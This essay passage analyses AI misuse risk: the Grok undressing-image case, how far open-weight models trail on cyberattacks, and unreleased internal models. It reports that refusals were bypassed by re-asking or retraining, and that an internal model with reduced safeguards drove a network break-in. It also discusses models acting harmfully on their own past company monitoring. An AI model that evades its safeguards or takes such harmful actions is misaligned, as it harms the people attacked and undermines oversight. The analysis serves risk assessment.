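A second case began at the end of December 2025, when users of X found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. In January, X limited image editing in posts to paying subscribers, then said it had stopped Grok from putting real people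 in revealing clothes.

Software that makes fake nude pictures had existed for years. On X, anyone could now make one for free by replying to a post, and the picture appeared in public. In the formula's terms, A and F were both very high for a skill that many image models already had.

Neither case was a catastrophe by California's definition or the stricter one used in the MIT survey. A bot needs very little skill to insult people, but few models could help much with a biological weapon, so S matters more for the worst harms than it did in these cases. The cases show that a developer's carelessness can matter more than a model's rank, and a developer that makes such mistakes with a weak model may well make them with a strong one.

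### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the hardest to safeguard. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access, which a developer gives up when it publishes the parameters. The published model still refuses some requests, but users can often train the refusals away. When the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got it to comply just by asking again a few times.

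Publication also can't be undone, because a developer can't retrieve copies from other people's computers, whereas Anthropic could cut off every Fable 5 user at once. An attacker with a private copy can try as often as they like without anyone noticing, so F is higher for the same skill, and A probably is too.

The risk also lasts longer. The unguarded model in the table would cause 15 units of expected harm over three years if nothing changed. But defences improve, and people repair the flaws that older models can find. If this halved S, the chance that the model's skill is enough, each year, the total would be 8.75 units. Software updates can reduce S in this way for cyberattacks, but it is harder to protect people against a virus.

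In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on narrow cyber tasks and by almost seven on long attacks. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well on 70 narrow tests of particular cyber skills as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. On simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI regards the estimate for long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than narrow tasks.

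Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI found in May that, since January, open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or eight points, on its general index. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag on Epoch's cyber index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares the two models on three simulated networks with stronger defences.

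| Measure | Date of estimate | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Narrow cyber tasks, AISI | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long attacks on simulated networks, AISI | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Cyber index, Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Three newer simulated networks, AISI | December 2026 | About 5 months, from Mythos 5's release to Kimi's open weights |

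All of these lags are shorter than the year assumed in the invented example. If the unguarded model were only five months behind, its chance of being good enough would be closer to the leader's, and its expected harm would be more than 12.5 times the leader's.

Open-weight models are also cheap. At the developers' own prices, a full attempt at AISI's 32-step corporate network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

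### Why the lag can't be read off a ranking

A high general score doesn't guarantee that an open-weight model is good at attacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks in the summer, but it reached step 17 on average when NIST, the US standards agency, ran it on the 32-step network. The leading American models reached 28.5, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and similar work. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused the company of distilling Fable. If he is right, Fable's filters would have kept its best cyber answers out of the training data, so a safeguard on the leading model may have limited a rival's cyber skills. But this remains an allegation, and a company that doesn't train heavily for cyberattacks would get uneven results anyway.

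The gap closed quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its parameters in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publication. AISI still found that the model did about as well as Mythos 5 on the three newer networks, although neither model completed AISI's hardest one. Attacking a network takes planning, persistence and the use of stolen passwords as well as exploits, so removing one skill may leave most of the danger. Someone with the parameters could also try to train the skill back in.

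Open-weight models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue is right about technology companies whose skilled staff can put a new model to work as fast as their attackers can, but Papadatos is right about most organisations, which have no one to do this.

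### The models no ranking lists

Companies that rank AI models do so mainly for customers, and they can test only the models developers let them use. Developers use and test new models internally before selling them, and may never sell some. A market ranking therefore leaves out the strongest models by design.

Mills drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources for the November account of employees' fears. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than any they sold. There is also public evidence of the models' strength, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

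OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that an internal-only research model, run with reduced safeguards, was the main driver of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved but played a smaller part.

European rules on reporting AI incidents, like the rankings, leave out models that are not on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk, but only once a model goes on the market. OpenAI never put its internal research model on sale.

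Keeping a model inside the company reduces A for misuse, since outsiders can't use it. It does much less to reduce the risk that the model takes harmful actions by itself. Staff may give an internal model access to the company's code and computers, and they switch off safeguards to find out what it can do. For this kind of risk, A becomes the chance that the model attempts something harmful, and F the chance that the company's own monitoring and containment fail. Both could be higher when the model is used inside the company than when customers use it.

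Anthropic accepted this point in its reply to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility covered training and its own use of models, that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the replies as Mills reports them, neither company denied that its internal models were much stronger than its public ones.

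Some people in the industry want companies to keep their most capable models internal permanently and sell only products built with them. This would reduce misuse but also make market rankings a worse guide to how capable the best models are. The public might see the same few products at the top for a year while the companies' internal models advanced by several generations.

### The leader as a preview

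The best argument for judging danger by capability rank is that the top model on sale, even if well guarded, shows what people will soon be able to download without safeguards. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have the same capabilities.

Events since July support this view. AISI had warned that its estimate of four to seven months might not hold for the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. An open-weight model could have taken much longer to match them. But Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 roughly five months after Mythos 5 came out, and AISI had found Mythos 5 to be about as good as Mythos Preview. The leading model's skill in June was therefore an accurate forecast of what an open-weight model could do by the end of the year.

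The next forecast is more worrying. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what someone could do with an unguarded model of equal skill, not what a customer could do with the Astra models. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, such a model would appear on the internet between January and April 2027.

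This forecast comes from a direct test of attacks, not a general ranking. The distinction matters because Kimi K3's scores are uneven, and anyone who relied on its general benchmarks would have expected a dangerous open-weight model several months too early. AISI also says its results support no conclusions about other skills, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. The forecast is also about what other models will do later, while the sixth premise claims that the leader is the most dangerous model now.

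How much warning people get also depends on which model they watch. A hospital that needs a year to replace vulnerable equipment can't finish in five months, even if it starts on the day the leading model goes on sale. It would have to hear about the model's skill before the release, when no ranking could yet include the model.
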